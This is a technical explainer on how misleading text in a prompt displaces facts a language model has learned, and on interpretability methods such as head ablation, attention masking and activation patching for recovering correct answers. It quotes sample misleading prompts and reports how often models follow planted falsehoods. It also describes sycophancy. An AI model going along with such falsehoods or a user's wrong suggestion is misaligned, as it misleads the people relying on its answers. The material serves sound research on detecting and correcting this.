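# Recovering correct factual answers from a language model misled by its prompt

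## How misleading text in a prompt displaces a known fact

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns during training that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and stores that association in its parameters. The prompt "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is" supplies a conflicting answer. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, or more precisely a context–memory conflict. Whether the model outputs "Warsaw" or "London" depends on the model, how well it learned the fact and, to a surprising degree, the wording around the question. Researchers have developed methods that make a misled model output "Warsaw", mostly without retraining it.

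The Polish example comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). Yu, Merullo and Pavlick made 62,992 prompts by pairing the countries of the world with each other's capitals. Their prompts follow the false sentence with a question ("Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"), whereas the example above starts the sentence again. They ran the prompts through GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, and counted how often the generated sentence contained each city. Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters, gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the city from the prompt 26% of the time.

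### From prompt to answer

Almost all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one piece at a time. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, so an answer can take several tokens. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the language of Argentina to complete, and one of its most likely continuations was "Cast", the beginning of "Castilian Spanish". Researchers studying misled models often look only at the first token of an answer. The *correct token* is the first token of the true answer, which the model gives when nothing misleads it (here "Warsaw"). The *false token* is the first token of the wrong answer that the misleading text suggests (here "London").

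The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at each token position is the *residual stream*.

Two kinds of component add this information: attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the last word of the prompt assigns a weight to every position up to that point, then adds a mixture of the information at the heavily weighted ones. An MLP works on one position at a time, and researchers have traced much of a model's factual knowledge to the MLPs. Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers.

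After the last layer comes the *readout*. It rescales the vector at the final position (the normalisation step) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each multiplication yields a single score, the token's *logit*. Write h for the rescaled final vector and u(t) for the unembedding vector of token t. Then:

logit(t) = u(t) · h

p(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(s)), with the sum running over all tokens s

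The second formula turns the scores into probabilities. Many experiments use greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. For the Polish prompt, the important number is the *margin*, the logit of "Warsaw" minus the logit of "London". The two cities are equally probable at a margin of zero, and London is about seven times as probable as Warsaw at a margin of −2.

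At the final "is", some heads attend to "Poland". Geva and colleagues, whose 2023 work Yu and colleagues build on, found heads that extract a fact from the position of its subject in this way. Here, the output of these heads pushes the residual stream towards "Warsaw". Other heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current wording and promote whatever came next. "The capital of Poland is" occurs twice in the prompt, and "London" followed it the first time, so induction heads push the residual stream towards "London". The readout works on the sum of both outputs in the residual stream.

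Because the final vector is a sum that includes each head's output, Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each head raised one city's logit relative to the other's. Some heads regularly promoted the memorised capital, while others promoted the one in the prompt. The researchers then changed the model's answers by rescaling single heads.

### Kinds of misleading text

The most direct way to mislead a model is to state a falsehood outright, and researchers have studied this method most. A question can also assume the falsehood while asking about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", an example from *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026). In the one model they tested, assuming a falsehood in this way misled the model far more often than openly asserting it.

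The strength of the presupposition also affects accuracy. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested questions about false claims at five levels of presupposition strength, from 0 to 4. With reasoning switched off, the open model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 72.7% accuracy at level 0 to 15.5% at level 4. Reasoning before answering reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. GPT-OSS 20B at medium reasoning effort fell from 78.8% to 29.6%, and Qwen 3 32B in thinking mode fell from 78.9% to 52.9%.

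Worked examples with false answers mislead a model by setting a pattern. In the prompt "Is Paris in France? No. Is Rome in Italy? No. Is Warsaw in Poland?", the pattern continues with "No", even though the prompt contains no false claim about Warsaw.

A user can also mislead a model by suggesting a wrong answer, as in "I think the capital of Poland is London, but I'm not sure. What is it?" Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with such suggestions sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues documented it across several assistants and traced it to the human preference data in their training. According to *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model's tendency to defer to a mistaken user is not interchangeable with its tendency to defer to a false document, so a measurement of one is weak evidence about the other.

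Misleading text can be true. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, put the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" in front of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and GPT-2 and Gemma-2B continued with "Chicago". They named this *context hijacking*. To mislead the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B, they had to add a remark about the Chicago river, and for LLaMA-2-7B they had to repeat the negated sentence several times.

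They then tested the effect at scale on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 factual prompts that each come with a true and a false answer. They put "Do not think of" and the false answer, as in "Do not think of Guam", before each prompt, up to five times. The share of prompts on which the false answer was more probable than the true one rose sharply, and more repetitions raised it further. This criterion is looser than requiring the text to cause a wrong answer, because a third token may be more probable than both candidates, and because the share includes prompts on which the model already preferred the false answer without the added text.

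Context hijacking is partly copying, in which the model repeats a word because it is in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues have evidence that a related word can also mislead the model, since putting "France" in the context favours the false answer "French". Niu and colleagues isolated the copying effect by putting a single random word, such as "Promotion", in front of a factual question and measuring the logits of that word and of the correct answer in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The random word's logit went up in every model. Words that normally had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 could become ten to a hundred times more probable.

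Niu and colleagues call this *contextual entrainment*. Unlike the effect of induction heads, it does not require earlier wording to recur. Meaning still affects its size. Before a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" shifted the model towards "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" shifted it towards "Asia".

The correct token's logit hardly changed in these experiments. Irrelevant or random context lowered it slightly in four of the five models, while the intruding word's logit rose much more. At least for irrelevant text, displacement therefore seems to come mostly from the rise in the intruding word's logit. Context from the same topic could even help. When a sentence about Russian came before "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B shifted away from "love" and "football" and towards "Spanish".

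### What makes a model follow the text

In the capitals data, Yu and colleagues found that models gave the memorised capital more often when the country's name was frequent in the training text, and adopted the city from the prompt less often when that city's name was frequent. Larger models also gave the memorised answer more often, first for common countries and then, as model size increased, for rarer ones. The study used one dataset and one wording, and its largest model had 2.8 billion parameters.

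Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested how far this holds in 31 open-weight models from four families: Pythia and GPT-2 again, plus the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3. The models ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Some were base models, which only continue text, and others had been post-trained into assistants or reasoning models. The capitals set had 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries. Five further sets asked for an athlete's sport, a book's author, a company's headquarters, a company's founder and a country's official language. Each model generated up to ten tokens by greedy decoding, and the researchers classified the answer by which of the two names it contained. For some follow-up tests they also used a second method, which compared the probabilities of the two names and gave closely matching shares of memorised answers.

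Their most uniform result came from replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. The share of answers taken from the prompt rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points and a range of 1 to 57. (The paper writes these shares of generated answers as probabilities.) The smallest increases were in GPT-2 models that already gave the prompt's answer more than 90% of the time with the single sentence and had little room to rise. Qwen3-32B went from 48% to 94%. With the passage, 27 of the 31 models gave the prompt's answer at least 90% of the time. The exceptions were the smallest Pythia and the three Ministral-3 Instruct models.

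No other factor had such a consistent effect. Larger models gave more memorised answers overall, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the memorised share, but within the Pythia family, larger models gave fewer for company headquarters. Country frequency had the expected effect in 17 of the 31 models and none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. To explain the lack of effect in Qwen3, Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models with much more training data may store even rare countries firmly, or that the frequency measure, which comes from general word counts, may not match Qwen3's training data well.

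Post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. These differences may not carry over to ordinary use, because all models received raw text without the usual chat formatting, and ten-token outputs are too short for a reasoning model to reason.

The wording of the question could matter more than any other factor. After the sentence about London, the researchers tried five ways of asking for the capital. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0% of cases under the question-and-answer format of Yu and colleagues, in 71% when the prompt started the sentence again, and in 95% when it continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A test using only the first format would have suggested that this model never gives the memorised answer after a misleading prompt. The 71% is also hard to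 reconcile with a simple explanation based on induction heads, because restarting the sentence repeats its wording exactly and should make copying easiest.

Oddly, Pythia-2.8B followed the false sentence more often when it was further from the question. It did so 92.5% of the time with 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the two, but only 40.7% of the time when the researchers moved the false sentence directly before the question. The same unrelated text had the opposite effect in two other models, lowering the rate by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model.

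When the prompt stated the false sentence twice, Pythia models of every size gave in-context answers 85% to 97% of the time. Negating the sentence ("is not London") had almost no effect on the smallest model, which still preferred the city the prompt had ruled out, but it cut the 12-billion-parameter model's preference for that city from 51% to 9%. Context hijacking by negation may therefore be largely a weakness of small models, though the largest Pythia model still showed it to some extent.

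Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the readout to the residual stream after every layer, as if each layer were the last, and compared the scores of the two capitals to see where in the network the outcome becomes visible. In all the families, the scores separated decisively only in the second half of the layers.

Much larger chat models can also be misled. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, with one false sentence placed before each question. The models gave the false answer 72% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and how well known the subject was. On a sample of 100 of these questions, adding an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors lowered the rate to 6% for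 GPT-5.5 and 71% for DeepSeek V3, with the other three in between.

A model is often right to follow its prompt. Argentina's men were football world champions until the 2026 final, and a model whose training ended before that match should accept a prompt that reports Spain's victory. If a story is set in a world where London is the capital of Poland, the model should answer "London" when asked for Poland's capital in that story. A model can also go along with a false statement while attributing it to someone else. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a labelled block of the prompt and found that when Qwen3-8B used such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. They also translated the model's middle-layer states into words, and terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly than when the prompt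 contained no such fact. This analysis mostly used text written by a fine-tuned version of the model, but they report similar results from the prompt alone.

### Displaced facts and missing facts

When a model says the capital of Poland is "London", it may have learned that the capital is Warsaw but been misled by the prompt, or it may never have learned the capital. The output is the same in both cases, but a method can recover the fact only in the first. If a method appears to recover a fact the model never learned, the answer must have come from somewhere else.

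Fouilhé and colleagues also asked every question without the false sentence, to check whether the models knew the answer. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author for 0% of the books, so their acceptance of a false author is not evidence that context overrides memory. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered 85% or more of the questions on capitals and official languages correctly, so on those topics the false sentence competed with facts the models usually knew.

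The two cases are less distinct than they appear from these percentages. Models that could not produce an author's name still assigned the right author a higher probability than a random wrong one at least half the time. But guessing would also be right half the time, so rates near half are weak evidence of any stored knowledge.

Researchers must choose how much evidence to require before they say a model knows a fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes a strict procedure that keeps only questions the model repeatedly answers correctly, under both greedy decoding and random sampling. The procedure then alters the input slightly and collects the questions for which the greedy answer becomes wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a looser standard, which admits more facts that the model recalls less reliably. It counts a fact as accessible if any tested rewording, instruction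 or decoding setting produces the right answer without adding hints.

A prompt can also displace a known answer without stating anything false. In *HACK* (2025), the prompts that led to wrong answers on questions within the model's knowledge included deliberate typos, invented personas and even instructions to be truthful. A wrong answer under a misleading prompt may therefore be partly due to the change in the prompt itself. A comparison with harmless text of similar form could test this.

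This report uses *misled case* for a question that the model answers correctly without the misleading text and wrongly with it. Many published figures also count questions that the model got wrong without the misleading text. Jeripity Venkata's 72% to 100% is an example, since his five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly when no false sentence was present. In a related test, he reminded each model of its earlier answer before giving the false sentence, and he reports results separately for the questions it had first answered correctly. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98% of its 279 correct questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93% of 234, and Llama 4 Maverick on 57% of 221. He scored the answers by simple text matching, and one correct answer per question is only modest evidence that the model knew the fact. Still, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most of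 these switches.

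## What counts as recovering the correct answer

Changing something inside a misled model can recover the correct answer to different degrees, and studies use the word "recovery" for more than one of them. The score of the correct answer, "Warsaw", may move closer to that of the false answer, "London", exceed it, or become the highest of any token. The model may also write a complete, correct answer, and it may still use the information in prompts that are correct. A method can achieve one of these results without achieving the next.

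### A better margin

The least demanding test looks only at the margin, the correct token's logit minus the false token's. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied contextual entrainment and measured the margin M three times for each question: on the clean prompt, on the prompt with the misleading text, and on that same misleading prompt with the intervention switched on. Three quantities follow:

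drop: D = M(clean) − M(misled)

gain = M(after intervention) − M(misled)

normalised recovery: R = gain / D

The logits in this example are invented:

| | Warsaw | London | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 14 | 8 | +6 |
| Misled prompt | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| Misled prompt after intervention | 12 | 10 | +2 |

The drop is 8, the gain is 4 and the normalised recovery is 0.5. Only half of the lost margin has been recovered, but the preference has flipped from London to Warsaw. The margin alone does not show that most of the gain comes from London falling by 3, while Warsaw rises by only 1.

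In this example, Warsaw overtakes London once R exceeds 0.25. For a question with a clean margin of +1 and a misled margin of −7, the drop is also 8, but R must exceed 0.875 for the correct answer to overtake the wrong one. Readers therefore cannot determine from an average R how many answers changed.

Zheng and Shi use logits because an intervention can shift probability to unrelated tokens, which changes the probabilities of both cities but not the difference between their logits. The choice of measure can affect conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared probability with logit difference in experiments with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. In GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

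Zheng and Shi include a case only if the clean prompt favours the correct token over the false one and D is at least 0.5. Their misleading text is a true sentence about something else, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before a question about China's capital. Such a sentence often does little harm, leaving nothing to recover. A tiny drop also makes the ratio meaningless, since a gain of 0.5 on a drop of 0.05 would count as a recovery of 10. For the same reason, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) filters out pairs with small denominators, leaving 229 of 256 pairs in one task.

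The rule kept 1,722 of Zheng and Shi's 2,280 test cases for Llama-3.1-8B. It kept 92% of the cases about associations such as countries and capitals, but only 49% of those about attributes such as the colour of a banana. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered the average recovery in one of their comparisons from 0.997 to 0.885, which is consistent with small drops inflating the ratio.

This rule is looser than the definition of a misled case. It includes questions whose margin falls from +6 to +5, even though the correct answer still scores higher than the other candidate. It also includes questions on which a third token outranks both candidates even without the misleading text.

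R exceeds 1 when the intervention makes the margin larger than it was on the clean prompt. If the intervention in the example had produced 15 for Warsaw and 5 for London, the gain would be 12 and R would be 1.5. This *over-recovery* does not mean that the model corrected more answers. When Zheng and Shi switched off their main set of attention heads, R averaged 1.464, and they treat such values as effect sizes, not percentages.

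Studies differ in what 100% means. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the same ratio as Zheng and Shi, so 100% means a return to the clean value. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) divides the change by the margin before the intervention, so 100% means the margin is now zero, and a higher value usually means the model's preference has reversed. The invented intervention would score 200% on this scale and 50% on Zheng and Shi's.

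### The correct token ranked first

Suppose that after the intervention a third token, "Kraków", scores 12.4. Warsaw still scores 12 and London 10, so the margin is still +2 and R is still 0.5, but the model outputs "Kraków".

A stricter margin compares the correct token with whichever other token scores highest:

M* = logit(correct) − highest logit among all other tokens

Here M* is −0.4. It is positive exactly when greedy decoding outputs the correct token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) use a version of this margin to study wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. They compare only tokens that contain a letter or a digit, so even when their margin is positive, the model could start its answer with a line break or a quotation mark in free generation.

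Wrong answers other than the planted one can be common. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) classified 2,350 answers that small Qwen, Phi and Llama models gave after reading a misleading passage. The models repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of cases, gave another wrong answer in 36.2%, and answered correctly in 4.3%. The study did not limit its questions to ones the models could answer from memory, so the share of other wrong answers may be lower when a passage misleads a model that knew the correct answer.

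The margin can also improve while every answer stays wrong. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) disrupted factual recall in Qwen3-30B-A3B by adding random noise to the subject's tokens. This model sends each token through a few of its many specialised MLPs, or experts. Restoring one expert's contribution raised the margin by 0.463 on average over 128 test questions. The correct token's probability rose in 67.2% of cases and its rank improved in 65.6%, but it never reached first place. The experiment used noise rather than misleading text, but the margin can improve without correcting the answer under any kind of disruption.

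### A correct full answer

The correct first token does not guarantee the correct answer. The capital of Costa Rica is San José, and if "San" is a token of its own, a model that starts with it can still answer San Salvador. Two 2026 papers share the main title *On the Tip of the Tongue*. The one on "first-token cueing" gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Across 16 models, 7.4% of the wrong answers given before cueing already began with that token. In the experiments in the other paper, by Ruscio and Thompson, most answers stayed wrong after the first token had been recovered.

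A correct answer can also begin with a token other than the expected one, for example when a model uses another name for the same thing or starts with a whole sentence. In tests for *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Llama model began with a name in only 52% to 59% of its outputs, depending on the condition, and began the others with sentences such as "There is no information". Qwen3.5-35B-A3B began with a name for 674 of 675 question pairs. First-token measures therefore suit some combinations of model and prompt much better than others. Ruscio and Thompson checked this in advance by requiring more than 70% of a model's fully correct answers to begin with an accepted first token, and the actual shares were 94.7% to 100%.

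Scoring full answers takes more than searching for the correct word, because a search for "Warsaw" would accept "The capital is London, not Warsaw". Davide and Collovà had two people judge the generated text without knowing which intervention had produced it. The two agreed on 84% of their correct-or-incorrect judgements.

The best evidence comes from studies that measure a margin and then let the model generate its answer. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, gave models a procedure to follow, such as vegan cooking, and a retrieved text that partly contradicted it, such as a recipe with eggs. Copying internal values from a run with compatible text shifted the margin towards valid answers. When the models continued generating after an intervention on these values, the share of valid answers rose by 5.94 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and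 5.48 points in Qwen3-14B. The improvement is modest, since conflicting text had left only 13.9% and 23.0% of their answers valid across the benchmark.

### No loss when the context is helpful

A method that always favours memory would correct "London" to "Warsaw", but it would also make an older model name Argentina as football world champions when the prompt correctly reports Spain's victory. The strictest test therefore adds prompts with helpful context and counts the answers that the method spoils:

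loss = questions answered correctly before the intervention and wrongly after it / questions answered correctly before it

The difference in overall accuracy is less informative, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. The number of prompts also matters, because finding no losses among 25 helpful prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true loss rate of up to about 11%.

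Jiang, Cao and colleagues' benchmark suits this test because it pairs each task with both compatible and conflicting text. Tests without misleading text are also useful, but they measure something different. A model can complete ordinary factual sentences as well as before but be worse at using new information from its prompt.

Reducing false answers to misleading prompts does not always increase correct ones. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on 959 multiple-choice questions that included the option "Insufficient information". Some prompts contained a true statement about the wrong year, place or entity. The researchers told the models to answer only from applicable context and otherwise to abstain. With this instruction, on questions the models could answer without context, they chose the answer suggested by the statement 15.1% of the time, down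 from 29.3%. The share of correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models abstained 77.9% of the time.

The models were following the instruction when they abstained, but reporting only the first figure would make the result look like a recovery. Accuracy also fell by about seven points when the prompt contained only the correct information. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, misled answers and abstentions together.

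### What the percentage is a share of

The same number of recovered answers can produce very different percentages, depending on which errors are counted. Without any context, Qwen3-8B answered 388 of the 959 MisleadQA questions correctly. A false statement led it to choose the suggested wrong answer on 247 of these (63.7%). Suppose that a method corrects 124 of those 247 answers and changes nothing else, and that the model's only other errors with the false statement are on the 571 questions it failed without context. The method then corrects about 50% of the errors caused by the false statement, but about 15% of all 818 errors.

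| Denominator | Questions | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 959 | 12.9% |
| All errors with the false statement | 818 | 15.2% |
| Questions answered correctly without context | 388 | 32.0% |
| Misled cases | 247 | 50.2% |

The last row best measures whether a method restores displaced facts. The first row measures how much the method would help someone who asks all the questions. Neither row includes the damage to answers that were already correct.

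The rate among misled cases still depends on how well the test shows that the model knew the answer, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing. Wang and colleagues repeated the test without context on 200 questions, with the answer options in three different orders. Of the questions that models had answered correctly in the original order, they answered only 62.2% correctly in all three. The false statement misled the models 55.3% of the time on this smaller set, compared with 71.1% on the larger one. Some of the cases counted as misled were probably lucky guesses that changed when the false statement was added.

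The recovery rate also depends on how difficult the included cases are. First-token cueing fixed 65.5% of errors when the correct first token had originally ranked second to fifth, but only 30.3% when it had ranked below 1,000th. The same method would score 58% on a sample with 80% of its cases from the first group and 20% from the second, but 37% if those proportions were reversed.

Some researchers select cases by looking inside the model. Davide and Collovà tested 125 prompts, built from 25 facts and five ways of introducing a falsehood, and kept only the wrong answers for which the correct token was still visible in the middle layers. They report that removing the false token's direction from the hidden states corrected 11 of the 25 wrong answers that met this condition, or 44%.

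Detecting the correct answer inside a model does not count as recovering it if the model still outputs a wrong answer. *CoRect* (2026) examined 500 errors and found that in 282 of them (56%), the correct answer ranked first after some layer but was not the final prediction.

### Controls

A recovery rate also depends on what information the method requires in advance. A method is *answer-informed* if it requires the correct token and *answer-blind* if it does not, although an answer-blind method may still require the false one. Researchers need the correct token to measure the margin in either case. Ruscio and Thompson's main intervention raises a correct token that they supply, and they describe the result as a test of what is sufficient to change the output, not as a way of correcting unknown errors.

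A method that uses knowledge of the correct answer can be a good experiment, but a claim based on it needs several controls to show that the method succeeds because of the proposed mechanism.

Comparison with a random change of equal size rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have worked. A misled answer with a margin of −0.1 may flip after almost any disturbance. Ruscio and Thompson recovered at most 0.6% of first tokens in eight models when they moved the final hidden state a fixed distance in a random direction, and more than 80% when they moved it the same distance along the correct token's direction.

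A control intervention should change the model by as much as the method it is compared with. When a method removes a direction, the size of the change depends on how strongly the hidden state already points that way. In a model with 4,096-dimensional states, a typical random direction accounts for only about 1/64 of the state's length, so removing it is a much weaker intervention than removing a direction the model is using. When a method switches off attention heads, the equivalent control switches off the same number of heads chosen at random. Zheng and Shi found that doing this made the margin slightly worse on average.

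**Removing an unrelated token's direction** is a control that can rule out that removing any token's direction would have corrected the answer. Davide and Collovà corrected none of their 25 cases this way, and none by removing the correct token's direction. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used the same control to test whether removing a direction damages correct answers. In three models, removing an unrelated word's direction left every correct answer unchanged, while removing the direction of the concept in the question left only 61% to 72% unchanged.

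**A donor state from another fact** is a control for methods that copy hidden states from a successful run into a failing one. It rules out the possibility that states from any successful run would have helped, for instance by favouring short answers or city names. Ruscio and Thompson copied late-layer states between different wordings of the same question and recovered the correct first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, depending on the model. States from a different question recovered it in 0% to 12.0% of cases. Lu and colleagues found the same contrast for their single expert. Its contribution raised the margin by 0.463 when it came from the same fact and lowered it by 0.032 when it came from another.

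Using donors from other questions as a control can weaken a result that looks strong on its own. When Ruscio and Thompson copied only the outputs of late attention layers, they recovered up to 64.0% of first tokens, but they also recovered up to 35.5% with donors from other questions. The difference was statistically significant in only two of the eight models.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying a clean state into a corrupted run can show that the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, but not that the model needs it. A state copied from a late layer also carries the results of all earlier clean computation, so the fact may have entered the residual stream much earlier.

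**Held-out questions** guard against choosing a layer, set of heads or intervention strength that only happens to suit the researchers' examples. Lu and colleagues chose a layer on 128 questions and tested it on 128 others. In Mixtral, a second model, they chose layer 19, but layer 21 did slightly better on the new questions, so the evidence for layer 19 in particular is weak. They also repeated the choice of expert in Qwen3 while leaving out whole types of fact, such as citizenship or headquarters, and selected the same expert each time.

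New questions with familiar wording are an easier test than questions with new wording. When Zheng and Shi applied their intervention to a different sentence template, average recovery stayed positive in all four groups of relations, but for questions about categories, such as whether a sparrow is a bird, it fell from 1.721 to 0.968.

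## Weakening the attention heads that carry the misleading text

In the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", the word "London" can affect the next token only if attention heads carry information about "London" to the last position. Weakening those heads should lower the logit for "London" enough for the model to output "Warsaw", provided it still recalls the correct answer. The first attempts, in 2023, corrected few answers. By 2025, researchers could restore most of the lost accuracy on short factual questions, but only by making the model rely less on its prompt in general.

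### How a head copies a word

To set its attention weights, a head compares a vector computed from the last position with one computed from each position up to it, and scales the results so that they sum to one. It then passes the hidden vector at every position through two learned matrices and adds the weighted results to the residual stream. In the notation of Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, which leaves out normalisation and bias terms, the head's output is

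o = Σ α(p) · W_O W_V x(p), with the sum running over positions p

Here α(p) is the attention weight on position p, x(p) is the hidden vector there, and W_V and W_O are the two matrices. The head's direct contribution to the logit of a token t is the dot product u(t) · o.

Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on "London", and the transformed vector from that position has a dot product of 5 with London's unembedding vector. The position then adds 3.5 to London's logit. With an attention weight of 0.1, it would add only 0.5. Copying therefore requires both attention to the word and matrices that turn the word's hidden vector into one that raises the same word's logit.

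Kukreja and colleagues tested the second of these by replacing the information a head received from one word with that from another, while holding the attention weights fixed. The copying heads' outputs moved towards the new word and away from the old one more than those of control heads did. They also removed the repeated wording that triggers induction heads, which weakened copying but did not stop it. Rephrasing a question to avoid the words of the false sentence therefore probably would not prevent copying entirely. A single head can copy with and without repeated wording, and some heads spread their attention over several words and copy a mixture of them.

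### Finding the heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and researchers have used three main methods to find the ones that matter.

Logit attribution, the calculation that Yu and colleagues made for the two capitals, takes the least computation. It computes u(Warsaw) · o − u(London) · o for every head and averages the result over many prompts. But it measures only a head's direct contribution. A head may also matter because later heads use its output, and other heads may compensate when it is switched off.

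Patching tests a head by changing it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used a version called path patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the misleading prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Replace "London" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the prompt again and record the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt with one head's output taken from the second run and all other heads frozen at their values from the first.

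A head's score is the resulting change in the model's preference between London and Warsaw. Freezing the other heads keeps their reactions from affecting the score. Jin and colleagues had first scored heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to each one, but those scores also reflected the influence of other heads.

A learned mask searches for a combination of heads. Niu and colleagues gave each head a switch and trained the switches while leaving the model's own parameters alone. Zheng and Shi used a similar search, which minimises

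loss = −(average gain in margin) + λ × (average switch-off score)

The first term rewards combinations that favour the correct token over the distracting one. The second penalises switching off many heads, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Gradient descent cannot adjust a switch that is either on or off, so both teams trained a smooth, randomised approximation of it.

All three methods need the correct and the false token for each question used in the search. Researchers can then weaken the chosen heads on new questions without knowing either token, but someone still has to decide whether to do so for a given prompt.

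### Switching off, scaling and masking

Ablating a head usually means setting its output to zero. Scaling multiplies the output by a factor instead. A factor of zero is ablation, a factor above one strengthens the head's contribution, and a negative factor reverses it.

Attention masking is narrower. It stops the last position from attending to chosen words, such as the false sentence, and leaves the head free to attend to the rest of the prompt. Because attention weights must sum to one, the blocked attention moves elsewhere. Write P for the part of the head's output that comes from the masked text, U for the part that comes from everything else, and a for the share of attention on the masked text. If the head's inputs stay the same, then

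output before masking = P + U

output after masking = U / (1 − a)

When 60% of the attention is on the misleading text, masking removes P and makes U 2.5 times as large. Both changes can help. When Kukreja and colleagues separated the two effects, removing P accounted for most of the fall in the distracting words' scores, while enlarging U increased the heads' direct support for the correct token.

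### Early experiments with a few heads

In their best-known result, Yu and colleagues made Pythia-1.4B follow the false sentence more often. They found a "memory head" that promoted the memorised capital and multiplied its output by −0.7. This raised the share of answers naming the city in the prompt from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut the share naming the memorised capital from 43% to 4%.

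Recovering the memorised answer was much harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%, and weakening a head that promoted the prompt's city also raised it only slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, since MLPs store much of the factual knowledge. The memory head was also specialised for geography, as the directions its weights promoted most strongly corresponded largely to geographical words. When they applied the same settings to CounterFact, which covers many other subjects, both memorised and in-context answers became less common and invalid answers became more common.

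In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) had more success by strengthening heads that oppose copying. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", using only facts that the model completed correctly without the false sentence. GPT-2 ranked the false answer above the true one 96% of the time.

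Two late heads in GPT-2 provided about 70% of the attention heads' total opposition to the false token. They attended mainly to "Google", as the copying heads did, but lowered its logit rather than attending to "iPhone" and promoting "Apple". McDougall and colleagues described this behaviour in the same two heads in 2023 and called it copy suppression. Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Switching off every head that attends to the false word would therefore also remove some of the suppression of that word.

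Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by 2, 5, 10 or 100, which makes them suppress it more strongly. A factor of 5 worked best. With it, the true token beat the false one in 50% of cases, up from 4% in GPT-2 and 30% in Pythia. Since the model could answer every question, the true token overtook the false one in at least 48% of GPT-2's misled cases and 29% of Pythia's. However, the comparison covers only those two tokens. The prompts are also a slightly odd test of misleading text, because "Redefine" arguably asks the model to accept the new statement.

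The result may depend on the model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025) reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. If many heads contribute in Llama, changing two or three attention weights is unlikely to have as large an effect.

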